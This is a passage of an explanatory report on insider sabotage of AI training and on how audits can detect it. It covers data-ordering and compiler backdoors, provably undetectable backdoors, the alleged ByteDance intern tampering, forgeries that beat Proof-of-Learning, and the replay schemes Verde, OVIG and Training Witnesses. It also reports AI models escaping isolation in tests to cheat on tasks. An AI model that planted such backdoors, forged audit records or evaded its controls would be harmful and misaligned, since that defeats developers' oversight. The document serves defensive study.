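An insider can do damage even if every example is genuine and the code for the loss is correct. Take a model with one weight that starts at 0. Example A pulls the weight towards 1, example B pulls it towards −1, and each step moves it by a fraction η of the remaining distance. With η = 0.5, the two possible orders give

A, then B: 0 → 0.5 → −0.25

B, then A: 0 → −0.5 → 0.25

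The later example has more influence. With η = 0.1 the results are −0.01 and 0.01, so the effect of order shrinks with the square of the learning rate. One swap does very little, but an attacker who controls the order can arrange every batch in the run.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested this on two sets of images and one of news articles. They sorted examples or whole batches by how difficult a second model found them, which made the batches unrepresentative of the dataset. The table gives accuracy on test data, with ranges across four ways of sorting:

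| Dataset | Normal order | Individual examples rearranged | Whole batches rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 26–31% | 78–80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 18–31% | 51–54% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 57–89% | 90–92% |

The middle column overstates how well the attacked models did, because it shows their best accuracy at any point in training. They reached that accuracy during the first pass through the data, before the rearranging began. After that, the image models did little better than guessing.

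This sabotage is easy to notice, but Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor. They assembled batches of genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned images, much as *Winter Soldier* later did with text. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91 percent of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68 percent when they could not. With ordinary poisoned data, it worked 99 percent of the time.

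The models were small, and training passed through the same data 50 to 200 times. Large pretraining runs repeat far less of their data, so an attacker couldn't use a first pass to rate the examples. An insider could instead rate them in advance with an older model. If the specification fixed the data order, the attack would depart from it, and an auditor could detect this by recomputing the shuffle. Shumailov and colleagues note that developers rarely test or enforce the randomness of the order.

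### Compilers and libraries

Below the team's own code lie libraries and compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular chip. To make the model faster, compilers change the order of its arithmetic, and with the limited precision of computer numbers this can change the result. In the common 32-bit format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

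because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. In the image models that Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compiled, the outputs changed by at most about a millionth, and the compiled models made the same decisions as the originals on all the inputs tested.

Chen and colleagues then built models that amplify these tiny differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while decisions on ordinary inputs stayed the same. The attack worked on six models with three compilers. The attacker had prepared the model and the compilers were the official versions, so checking the compilers for tampering wouldn't have helped.

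Chen and colleagues found that compilation can change a model's decisions even without an attacker. In 31 of 100 popular public models, they found inputs that led to a different decision after compilation. This work concerns finished models, not training, but it means that a developer should test the compiled version that people will use. It also shows why a training specification has to include the exact compiler and libraries. Otherwise, two runs can both follow the specification and still produce different weights.

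### The ByteDance case

In the known public example of an insider disrupting training, ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged Tian had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated its resources. The company said the tampering affected a research project but no official projects, and it called online rumours that the incident involved more than 8,000 GPUs and losses above ten million dollars seriously exaggerated.

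The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), citing Bloomberg, in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Tian said on a podcast that month that another intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs. He said he responded by having GPT write a program to stop or freeze that intern's jobs, which he did about five times in ten days. He admitted misconduct but denied poisoning any model or touching anyone else's experiments.

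Within a day, five named former colleagues published a very different version. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, summarises their allegations, which cover March to July 2024:

- He added noise to the weights of a text model that a colleague's project depended on.
- He changed the optimiser so that training increased the error.
- He doubled the size of the training steps while the logs showed normal values.
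- He made the shuffling of the data depend on the time of day, so that nobody could reproduce a fault.
- He made machines occasionally skip synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job.

The colleagues also allege that scripts replaced files in PyTorch, the library the training software ran on, and restored the files' original modification dates. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) cautions that these are one side's claims and that the evidence and the courts must settle them. Tian had not publicly responded to the technical details by 15 October, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

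Nearly everything the colleagues describe would be a departure, and much of it was outside the project's own code, so reviewing that code wouldn't find it. They say that engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause until 30 July, and that the first affected project recovered once its author downloaded a fresh copy of the text model. If the fresh copy did fix it, comparing the shared file's fingerprint with that of the public original would have revealed the change in minutes. The alleged changes to logs and file dates would be a reason to keep such records where the people running the job cannot edit them.

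### AI agents with an engineer's permissions

AI agents now write much of the code at the companies that train large models. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Most of that code probably has little to do with loss functions or data mixtures. But an agent with bad intentions could affect training without breaking into anything, by proposing a harmful change in the normal way. If a hurried reviewer approved the change, it would become part of the specification.

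AI agents have also exceeded their permissions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal security tests in July, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, mainly to cheat on their assigned tasks.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An insider who controls the training process can, at least in theory, plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for several types of classifier in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

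One method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the two models differ. The method works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who query the model, and someone who examines the weights could find the part that checks signatures.

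The other method hides the backdoor even from testers who have all the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the correct data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. In a network whose first layer consists of random weights, an honest trainer draws those weights from a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. A malicious trainer makes the spread slightly larger in one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Shifting an input in that direction then has an unusually strong effect on the network and can change its answer.

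To find the backdoor, a tester would have to notice the extra spread without knowing where to look. With 10,000 inputs and a secret direction that involves 100 of them, there are more than 10²⁴¹ possible combinations. Computer scientists have good reasons to believe that no shortcut makes this search feasible, but they haven't proved it, and each version of the theorem depends on an assumption of this kind:

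| Backdoored model | What the tester may examine | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | inputs and outputs | secure digital signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features (a simple model built on random waves) | everything, including weights and data | certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard |
| Network with one hidden layer of random weights | everything, including weights and data | finding a sparse direction of extra spread is hard |

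The last two rows describe models far simpler than a modern language model. The random Fourier version also has another weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so the key gives its owner no special power.

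In later work closer to real systems, Bogdanov and colleagues built backdoors into deep networks by changing only the random numbers in the first layer. Honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor's owner can find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, which nobody else can feasibly do. However, the method works only if the first layer stays random throughout training and the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.

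Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, inserted a backdoor into already trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, which share their basic design with language models. The backdoor worked more than 93 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, and three existing detectors did little better than chance. Their proof of undetectability shows only that testers can't distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the clean one with random noise added to its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training would not produce such a noisy copy, so the noise itself might make a tester suspicious. Their own backdoor avoids the added noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

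The proof for language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) requires obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it functions. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the models without a backdoor in this proof have to contain scrambled components. A developer would be very unlikely to overlook those components in an ordinary transformer. None of these theorems covers a language model trained in the usual way, but they do rule out a general guarantee that thorough enough testing of the finished weights will find every backdoor.

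### Why an insider has more options than a data poisoner

An outsider who can only supply poisoned examples probably can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 1,000 labelled examples to recognise a secret class of triggers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the same triggers. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the attacker's model.

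Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Poisoned data is still hard to find, because the defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and before an attack possibly nobody has seen a single trigger. The argument also leaves out poisoned texts optimised for a particular secret, and it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. According to the argument, the ability to set random numbers or write weights directly makes an insider more dangerous in theory. Eggen and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer language model. No one without the key could feasibly trigger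 the backdoor, although an inspector might still notice that something was there.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists, just as washing hands removes germs that nobody can see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and explain the idea with a program that adds numbers.

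Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each result, and someone has planted a wrong answer to 37 + 58. The user picks a random number, such as 90, and asks three other questions:

37 + 90 = 27

58 − 90 = 68

27 + 68 = 95

The random number cancels out, leaving 95, the correct answer to the original question. The attacker can't predict which questions the user will ask, so a few planted errors will rarely affect the answers. Even if the program gave wrong answers to a random 15 percent of questions, all three answers would be right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common result would almost always give the correct answer.

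Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. The proofs make no assumptions about the suspect model, so they hold however its trainer tampered with it. But the methods require a task in which the user can replace one question with several random ones, and it is hard to see how to do this for a request to write a program or summarise a report.

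Simpler remedies work less reliably. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the developer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, but an attacker who knows about the noise can design a larger trigger. The signature backdoor can survive further training, and Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some models but not in others.

A more direct remedy for backdoors hidden in random numbers is to take control of those numbers away from the trainer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest having an auditor supply them or several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. The trainer would then have to prove that the run used these numbers and followed the agreed algorithm. This works if the trainer only provides computing power for someone else's specification. If the trainer also chooses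 the architecture, the data or the loss, a run that follows the specification can still produce a backdoored model, and the researchers leave that case as an open problem.

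## Checking a run by replaying parts of it

A training step is a calculation, so anyone with the same starting weights, data and settings can repeat it and compare the results. Auditors can use this to detect departures from the training specification, but not to detect whether the specification itself is malicious. Repeating a whole run takes as much compute as the original, so most designs repeat only a sample of the steps.

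### Commitments and random checks

A replay audit works as follows:

1. Before the run, the developer fixes the training specification.
2. During the run, the trainer saves checkpoints and publishes a commitment to each one and to the data used in between.
3. Once the commitments are public, the auditor picks some stretches of the run at random.
4. The trainer hands over the checkpoints and data for those stretches. The auditor checks them against the commitments, recomputes the steps and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

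A commitment is a fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. For a large dataset, the trainer can hash every example, hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and with it the trainer needs about 20 hashes to show that an example belongs to a committed set of a million.

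Commitments are useful even without replay. If someone overwrites a stored checkpoint after its fingerprint is public, anyone who loads the file can detect the change.

The trainer has to commit to its records of the run before the auditor chooses which steps to replay. Otherwise, the trainer could compute the chosen steps correctly and tamper with others, or edit the records to repair the chosen steps.

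Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the auditor replays 100 of them. If one step is false, the auditor catches it 10 percent of the time. If ten are false, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

An auditor who replays a random 10 percent of a run's steps has a 90 percent chance of catching an attacker who falsified 22 steps, and a 99 percent chance if the attacker falsified 44. For a given number of false steps, the chance depends on the share replayed and hardly at all on the run's length. In a run of 224,000 steps, like Microsoft's, an auditor who replayed a random 1 percent would have a 92 percent chance of catching an attacker who inserted one undeclared document into each of 250 steps (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰).

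Real runs are less favourable to the auditor, because a replay has to start from a saved checkpoint and developers don't save a trillion weights after every step. With ten checkpoints a day, a three-week run has about 210 stretches of roughly 1,070 steps each. If the attacker put all 250 false steps into one stretch, an auditor who replayed two stretches chosen at random would catch the attack only about 1 percent of the time. Random sampling is therefore likely to miss tampering that lasts only a few hours, though it works well against tampering that continues throughout a run.

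### Rounding errors and tolerance

A replay can also give slightly different weights when nobody has tampered with the run. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, as it did in the compiled models. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel threads, and how it splits them depends on the number of cores and the memory available. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde* that even arranging the same numbers differently in one GPU's memory can change the order.

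These differences grow as training continues. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, and replayed the training with the same starting weights and data order. They measured the distance between the two sets of weights on a scale where 1 is the distance between two unrelated training runs. The distance was 0.001 after replaying a single step and 0.96 after replaying the whole run of about 78,000 steps, so the honest replay ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Software settings that reduce randomness lowered the final distance to 0.57, but they slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. For a larger network, the settings did not reduce the distance.

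An auditor can limit the drift by replaying short stretches, each from the trainer's recorded weights, and accepting any result within a tolerance δ:

distance(replayed weights, recorded weights) < δ

This tolerance gives an attacker some room to alter the weights. Each check starts from the weights the trainer recorded, so it doesn't count deviations from earlier stretches. If δ is 0.001 on the scale above, an attacker who uses the whole tolerance in the same direction every time could in principle move the weights by 1.0 over 1,000 stretches. The real effect would usually be smaller because the honest gradients would counteract the push, as they do with small false gradients under robust averaging.

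A tolerance can also hide which data the trainer used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses "forgeability", the possibility of replacing some training examples with others that produce almost the same update. An attacker could train on one batch and record another. This is much harder if the specification fixes the contents of every batch in advance, because the attacker then needs harmful data that produces almost the same update as one particular batch.

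The tolerance can be zero if both sides perform exactly the same arithmetic. ByteDance's engineers did this on matching hardware to find faulty GPUs. Comparing results is harder in most of the designs below, because the trainer and the auditor may own different chips.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks that broke it

Jia and colleagues wanted to let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves, for example after someone stole it, and let customers check work they had outsourced. In their scheme, the trainer regularly saves the weights and records which examples went into each step, along with fingerprints of those examples and the settings. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date.

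The verifier first checks that the initial weights look random, so that nobody can start from a stolen model and pass its weights off as a random initialization. The statistical test rejected the smaller model's weights once they had been trained for about seven steps, and the larger model's after a single step. The test might not detect a backdoor hidden in the random numbers themselves.

For each pass through the data, the verifier replays only the few stretches where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that genuine updates tend to be small and that a forged history would contain at least one suspiciously large update. They also argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible history takes at least as much computation as training the model.

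But a forger doesn't need to work backwards. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes two forgeries that take little computation. All seven inventors of the scheme contributed to the paper.

In the first forgery, the forger draws a straight line from random weights to the finished model and records closely spaced points on it as checkpoints. The forger also declares a learning rate of almost zero and fills in random data. When the verifier replays a stretch, the weights barely move, so they stay within the tolerance of the next recorded point. The forgery passes even if the verifier replays every stretch, and producing it takes about one arithmetic operation per weight for each update.

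The second forgery exploits how the verifier chooses which stretches to replay. Fang and colleagues assumed that the verifier would check the five largest updates in each pass through the data. In each pass, the forger performs five genuine updates with a large learning rate and invents the rest. In the experiments, the verifier always checked the five genuine updates. Choosing updates at random would have prevented this.

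Fang and colleagues also tested a stricter tolerance, which requires the difference between the recorded and replayed updates to be smaller than either update. In the straight-line forgery, the replayed update is almost zero, so the rule allows almost no difference. This stopped all the attacks known at the time, but the researchers could not prove that it was the best possible rule or that no other attack would get past it.

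These forgeries support false claims of ownership, but an insider who replaces a company's model with one trained elsewhere would need the same kind of forged history. The straight-line forgery fails if the specification fixes the learning rate and the data in advance. If the company also publishes commitments throughout the run, the insider can't invent a history afterwards. Neither measure prevents deviations small enough to fall within the tolerance.

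In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different check, Proof-of-Training-Data. Models temporarily fit the examples they have just trained on unusually well, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint fits the data that the trainer claims to have used immediately before it in this way. This needs much less computation than replay. However, Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show this effect for all the declared data and still have trained on other data. In their tests, the method did not reliably detect added data. This is a serious gap for detecting poisoning, because an attacker usually adds examples and leaves the others unchanged.

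### Verde: two trainers and a referee

Arun and colleagues avoid sampling with Verde, in which a customer gives the same training job to at least two companies. If their results match, the customer accepts them. Otherwise, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

The referee looks for the first point at which the two calculations disagree. Until then both companies had the same numbers, so at least one of them must have made the next calculation incorrectly. Suppose the run has a million steps and the companies send 100 fingerprints in each round:

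```
steps 1–1,000,000      → first mismatch in 370,001–380,000
steps 370,001–380,000  → first mismatch in 372,401–372,500
steps 372,401–372,500  → first mismatch at step 372,468
step 372,468           → first mismatch in one operation
```

Between rounds, the companies rerun the disputed part and record more checkpoints. In total, they repeat about 1 percent of the run. Sending 20 fingerprints per round would require less storage but raise the repeated share to about 5 percent. The companies don't fingerprint every step in the original run because it would take too long. Hashing the weights and optimiser state of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip.

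The last line of the diagram is the second stage of the search. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, each of which takes the output of earlier ones. Both companies send fingerprints of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. What happens next depends on the type of disagreement:

- If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model's definition.
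- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for proof that it came from the agreed checkpoint or an earlier operation.
- If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee repeats that one operation.

Even the last case takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large operation into smaller ones and continue the search.

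Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one company is honest. It also catches a single false step, which random sampling would probably miss. But if every company is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, and if they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore warn against using companies that might collude or that rent space in the same data centre.

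The search requires honest companies to get identical results on different chips, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs additions in a fixed order. In a matrix multiplication, for example, a GPU can compute different entries of the result in parallel, but RepOps makes it add up the terms of each entry in sequence.

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-weight Llama model | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
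| Training the same model | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Fine-tuning small add-on matrices for an 8-billion-weight Llama model | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

At the lowest of these overheads, two companies together would use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. RepOps also works only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU, while large runs use less precise numbers on thousands of GPUs. Arun and colleagues expected the same principle to work across many GPUs, including for the sums that AllReduce computes, but had not built this.

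### OVIG: a boundary on gradient differences

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts small numerical differences but aims to make the tolerance too narrow for an attacker to use. It is designed for organisations that pay another company to fine-tune a model.

The trainer saves the weights and optimiser state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps, and publishes commitments to them on a blockchain, a public ledger that is hard to rewrite. A random number that becomes available only after the commitments are published determines which intervals a committee will replay. After replaying an interval, the committee has its own weights and the trainer's. It computes a gradient for each set on the same batch and compares the two gradients entry by entry.

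The committee then sorts the differences by size and compares them with a limit at each of 23 percentiles, using separate limits for absolute and relative differences. The median difference must be below one limit, the 90th percentile below another, and so on. A single total distance could hide a large change to a few weights, whereas the percentiles show how the differences are distributed. Unlike the distance between weights, gradients also reflect how much a change in the weights affects the training task.

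An honest party sets the boundary by replaying a short early part of training on different types of GPU, recording the largest differences and multiplying the resulting limits by three. Su and colleagues used ten types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Even without tripling the limits, at most 0.43 percent of honest steps exceeded the boundary. When they reused a boundary with a different dataset, the committee rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest intervals.

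The first tests of OVIG covered four departures from the specification, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and changing one token of the input. OVIG caught every instance in the intervals it checked, and the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times as large as the boundary allowed.

A second test used an attacker who knew the boundary. The attacker added a small gradient to each honest one, to make the model change its answer in 100 cases where its first and second choices were almost equally likely. In each case, the attacker made the addition as large as the check would allow. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights:

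| Check | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Proof-of-Training-Data | 86% |
| Proof-of-Learning, every step | 0% |
| Proof-of-Learning, intervals of 100 steps* | 13% |
| Proof-of-Learning, intervals of 2,000 steps* | 100% |
| OVIG, intervals of 1 to 2,000 steps* | 0% |

*From a separate experiment on interval length.

Su and colleagues built their own versions of the rival methods for this comparison. The Proof-of-Learning results show how much tampering a tolerance on the distance between weights can allow when intervals are long. Under OVIG, 100 attacked steps raised the score of the attacker's preferred answer by only about 0.000003, compared with 0.62 without a check. If the effect added up evenly over a million steps, it would reach about 0.03, enough to change only very close decisions, but Su and colleagues did not test an attack that long.

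The zeros apply only to intervals that the committee opens. For a run of a million steps with intervals of 2,000 steps, Su and colleagues recommend checking 5 or 10 percent of the intervals. At 5 percent, the committee opens 25 of 500 intervals, and tampering confined to one interval escapes detection 95 percent of the time. To deter such tampering, OVIG has the trainer pay a deposit in advance, and the trainer loses some or all of it if a check fails. In the example, the required deposit is $493.

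That might deter a company that wants to save on computing costs, but not a government that wants a backdoor. According to the formula that Su and colleagues give, with a 5 percent chance of detection and a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, each extra dollar that an attacker would gain from tampering adds

(1 − 0.05) / (0.05 − 0.005) = about 21 dollars

to the necessary deposit. If controlling a model were worth $1 billion to the attacker, the deposit would have to be about $21 billion.

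Su and colleagues calculated that, with these settings and a committee of five, verification adds 14.3 percent to the computation of an unverified run. Their calculation is for a run that uses plain gradient descent to train only one part of Qwen3-4B, containing about 25 million weights. Saving at long intervals instead of at every step makes this possible and reduces the stored evidence from about 91 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

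Unlike plain gradient descent, AdamW, which Microsoft used, keeps an optimiser state of running averages that influence many later steps. An attacker could falsify these averages at the end of an interval without changing the weights. Anyone who replayed the next interval would start from the false averages and reproduce the harmful steps exactly. OVIG compares the replayed optimiser state with the recorded one, but Su and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on that state, so their results don't show whether the comparison is strict enough. They also assume that whoever sets the boundary and most of the committee are honest.

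### Training Witnesses: a record made during the run

Liu and Sharma designed their method for researchers who want to prove which data they trained on. The trainer's own machines do the replaying, while training continues, and produce a record that an outsider can check on an ordinary processor.

At each step, the software records fingerprints of the batch, the weights and the optimiser state before the step, and then of the new weights and optimiser state. Only after that does it draw a random number that decides, with a probability of 1 percent, whether the machine must repeat the step. Every record includes the hash of the previous one:

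record 3 = contents of step 3 + hash(record 2) + signature

Altering record 2 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in record 3. An attacker would have to rewrite every later record to hide the change. The software also signs each record with a new key and discards the old key.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix by a much narrower matrix of fixed random numbers and hash the small result, called a sketch. A simple sketch would be the sum of each row of weights. Changing one weight would change the sum, but an attacker could keep the sum the same by raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount. With l different random sums per row, a change can leave all of them intact only if it affects at least l + 1 weights in that row. When the machine repeats a step, it also compares one randomly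 chosen weight exactly. This check is more likely to catch tampering when many weights were altered.

In the worst case, the proof guarantees very little. Suppose an attacker changes only the weights, in a way the sketch can't register, and has to alter at least 100 of 2 billion. The guaranteed chance of detection per false step is then

0.01 × 100 / 2,000,000,000

or one in two billion. The measured results are much better. Swapping training data also changes the optimiser state, which the machine compares in full, so a repeated step normally exposes the swap. Repeating 1 percent of steps was enough to detect almost all attacks that replaced, added or removed as much data as a poisoner would typically need. These attacks were spread evenly over the run, so the results don't apply to an attacker who confines the poison to a few steps.

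Liu and Sharma also let an attacker optimise against the sketch on a model with 100 million weights. The attacker tried to change the model's behaviour on chosen texts while keeping both its behaviour on the training data and the sketch unchanged. The sketch still revealed every change that had a meaningful effect.

The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. These figures come from training on 100 million tokens with two GPUs. A model with 2 billion weights would normally train on about 400 times as many tokens. A large cluster might also have different bottlenecks, so the overhead there is uncertain.

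The greatest weakness is the attestor, the program that signs the records and supplies the secret part of the random choice. It runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to hide the keys, and they assume the trainer can't forge its behaviour, copy it or modify it unnoticed. A trainer who extracted the keys could predict which steps the machine would have to repeat, or sign a completely invented record. Liu and Sharma briefly tested the attestor by telling an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 to produce a false record, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. A cryptographic proof or a chip with protected keys could replace the scrambled code.

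| | Verde | OVIG | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user has to trust | at least one trainer; identical arithmetic | the party that sets the boundary; most of the committee; trainers who respond to penalties | the attestor on the trainer's computer |
| What it catches | any difference from the honest trainer's result, even in one operation | deviations that visibly change gradients, if they fall in a checked interval | false steps, with about 1% probability each for swapped data |
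| What it can miss | errors that all trainers share | tampering in unchecked intervals; attacks on the optimiser state | brief tampering; anything, if the attestor fails |
| Largest model tested | 1 billion weights in training, 8 billion in fine-tuning | 4 billion, with only part of the model trained | 2 billion |
| Cost | at least two runs, each 67% slower in the best Llama training test | 14.3% more computation (calculated) | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

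### When trainer and verifier belong to the same company

All three designs assume that one party trains the model and a different party wants to check it. A large AI developer checking its own run has several advantages. It already saves checkpoints and fixes the data order, it doesn't have to hide the weights from its auditors, and it can replay on the same type of chip and require the results to match exactly. Replaying 1 percent of a run like Microsoft's would take about 41,000 GPU-hours, or five hours on the whole cluster. If the auditors use fewer GPUs, their software has to add up the gradients in the same order as the full cluster did.

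A replay may miss tampering if one insider controls both the training and the audit. This person could change the specification after the run, replace commitments along with the checkpoints, influence which parts of the run the auditors replay, or edit their report. An insider could also tamper with something that the trainer and the auditor share, such as the PyTorch library. In the ByteDance case, scripts allegedly replaced PyTorch files. If an auditor installed the same altered library, a replay would reproduce the false results exactly. Two teams using Verde would likewise agree with each other if both had installed it. Training Witnesses would be especially exposed to an insider with full control of the training machines, because both the replay and the attestor run on them.

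A company can make this harder by dividing control. A separate team could build the software from the locked specification, obtain the libraries independently, and replay on machines that the training team can't access. The training cluster could also immediately send each commitment to an outside organisation. At 32 bytes per step, the commitments for 224,000 steps take up only about 7 megabytes, and they don't reveal the weights. The insider then couldn't rewrite the run's history, even with access to every computer in the company.

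The outside organisation could also choose which stretches to replay, using random numbers that nobody at the company can predict. But it couldn't tell from the commitments alone whether the auditors had replayed those stretches or just copied the expected fingerprints and reported that everything matched. To check, someone outside both teams could secretly arrange a harmless false step in a small trial run and see whether the auditors report it.

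This division protects against one person, or against an AI agent with permissions on only one side. An executive with authority over both teams could still overrule them, and an AI agent that maintains the software for both could alter both copies. Replay can reduce the number of people a company has to trust, but at least one person or organisation with access to the evidence has to be independent of the attacker.

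## Cryptographic proofs of training and attested hardware

Anyone who relies on a replay audit has to trust that the auditors repeated the steps. Two technologies could reduce the need for that trust. The first is a cryptographic proof, a file that the trainer's machines produce and anyone can check quickly. A proof of a false result has practically no chance of passing, but proofs of training are still far too slow for a large run. The second is attested hardware, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. This is much faster, but someone with physical access to the machines can sometimes defeat it.

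### Succinct and zero-knowledge proofs

A succinct proof is a short file showing that a computation has a certain result. The prover makes the proof, and the verifier checks it with much less work than repeating the computation would take.

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. A company could use one to show a regulator that weights with a certain fingerprint came from a dataset with a certain fingerprint, without revealing the weights or the dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often call succinct proofs "zero-knowledge" even when they hide nothing. For a company that checks its own runs, secrecy matters less than succinctness, because its auditors may see the weights anyway.

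### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication. In the small example used earlier for detecting faulty chips, the first entry of the product was

1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19

Recomputing a matrix multiplication from a large model takes a verifier a lot of computation, because the result has millions of entries and each is a sum of thousands of products. The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at a single point.

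It treats each list of numbers as a function. The row (1, 2) becomes a(x) = 1 + x, which equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. The column (5, 7) becomes b(x) = 5 + 2x. The prover claims that a(0) × b(0) + a(1) × b(1) = 19, and the check goes as follows:

1. The prover sends the product of the two functions, g(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
3. The verifier picks a random number, such as 10, and checks that g(10) = a(10) × b(10). Both sides are 275.

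Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 20. The true g would fail the second step, so the prover has to send another function, such as 6 + 6x + 2x². This passes the second step, because 6 + 14 = 20, but at x = 10 it gives 266 instead of 275. Two different functions of this type agree at no more than two points, and the prover has to commit to one before learning which point the verifier will pick. In many proof systems, the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so a false function has practically no chance of passing.

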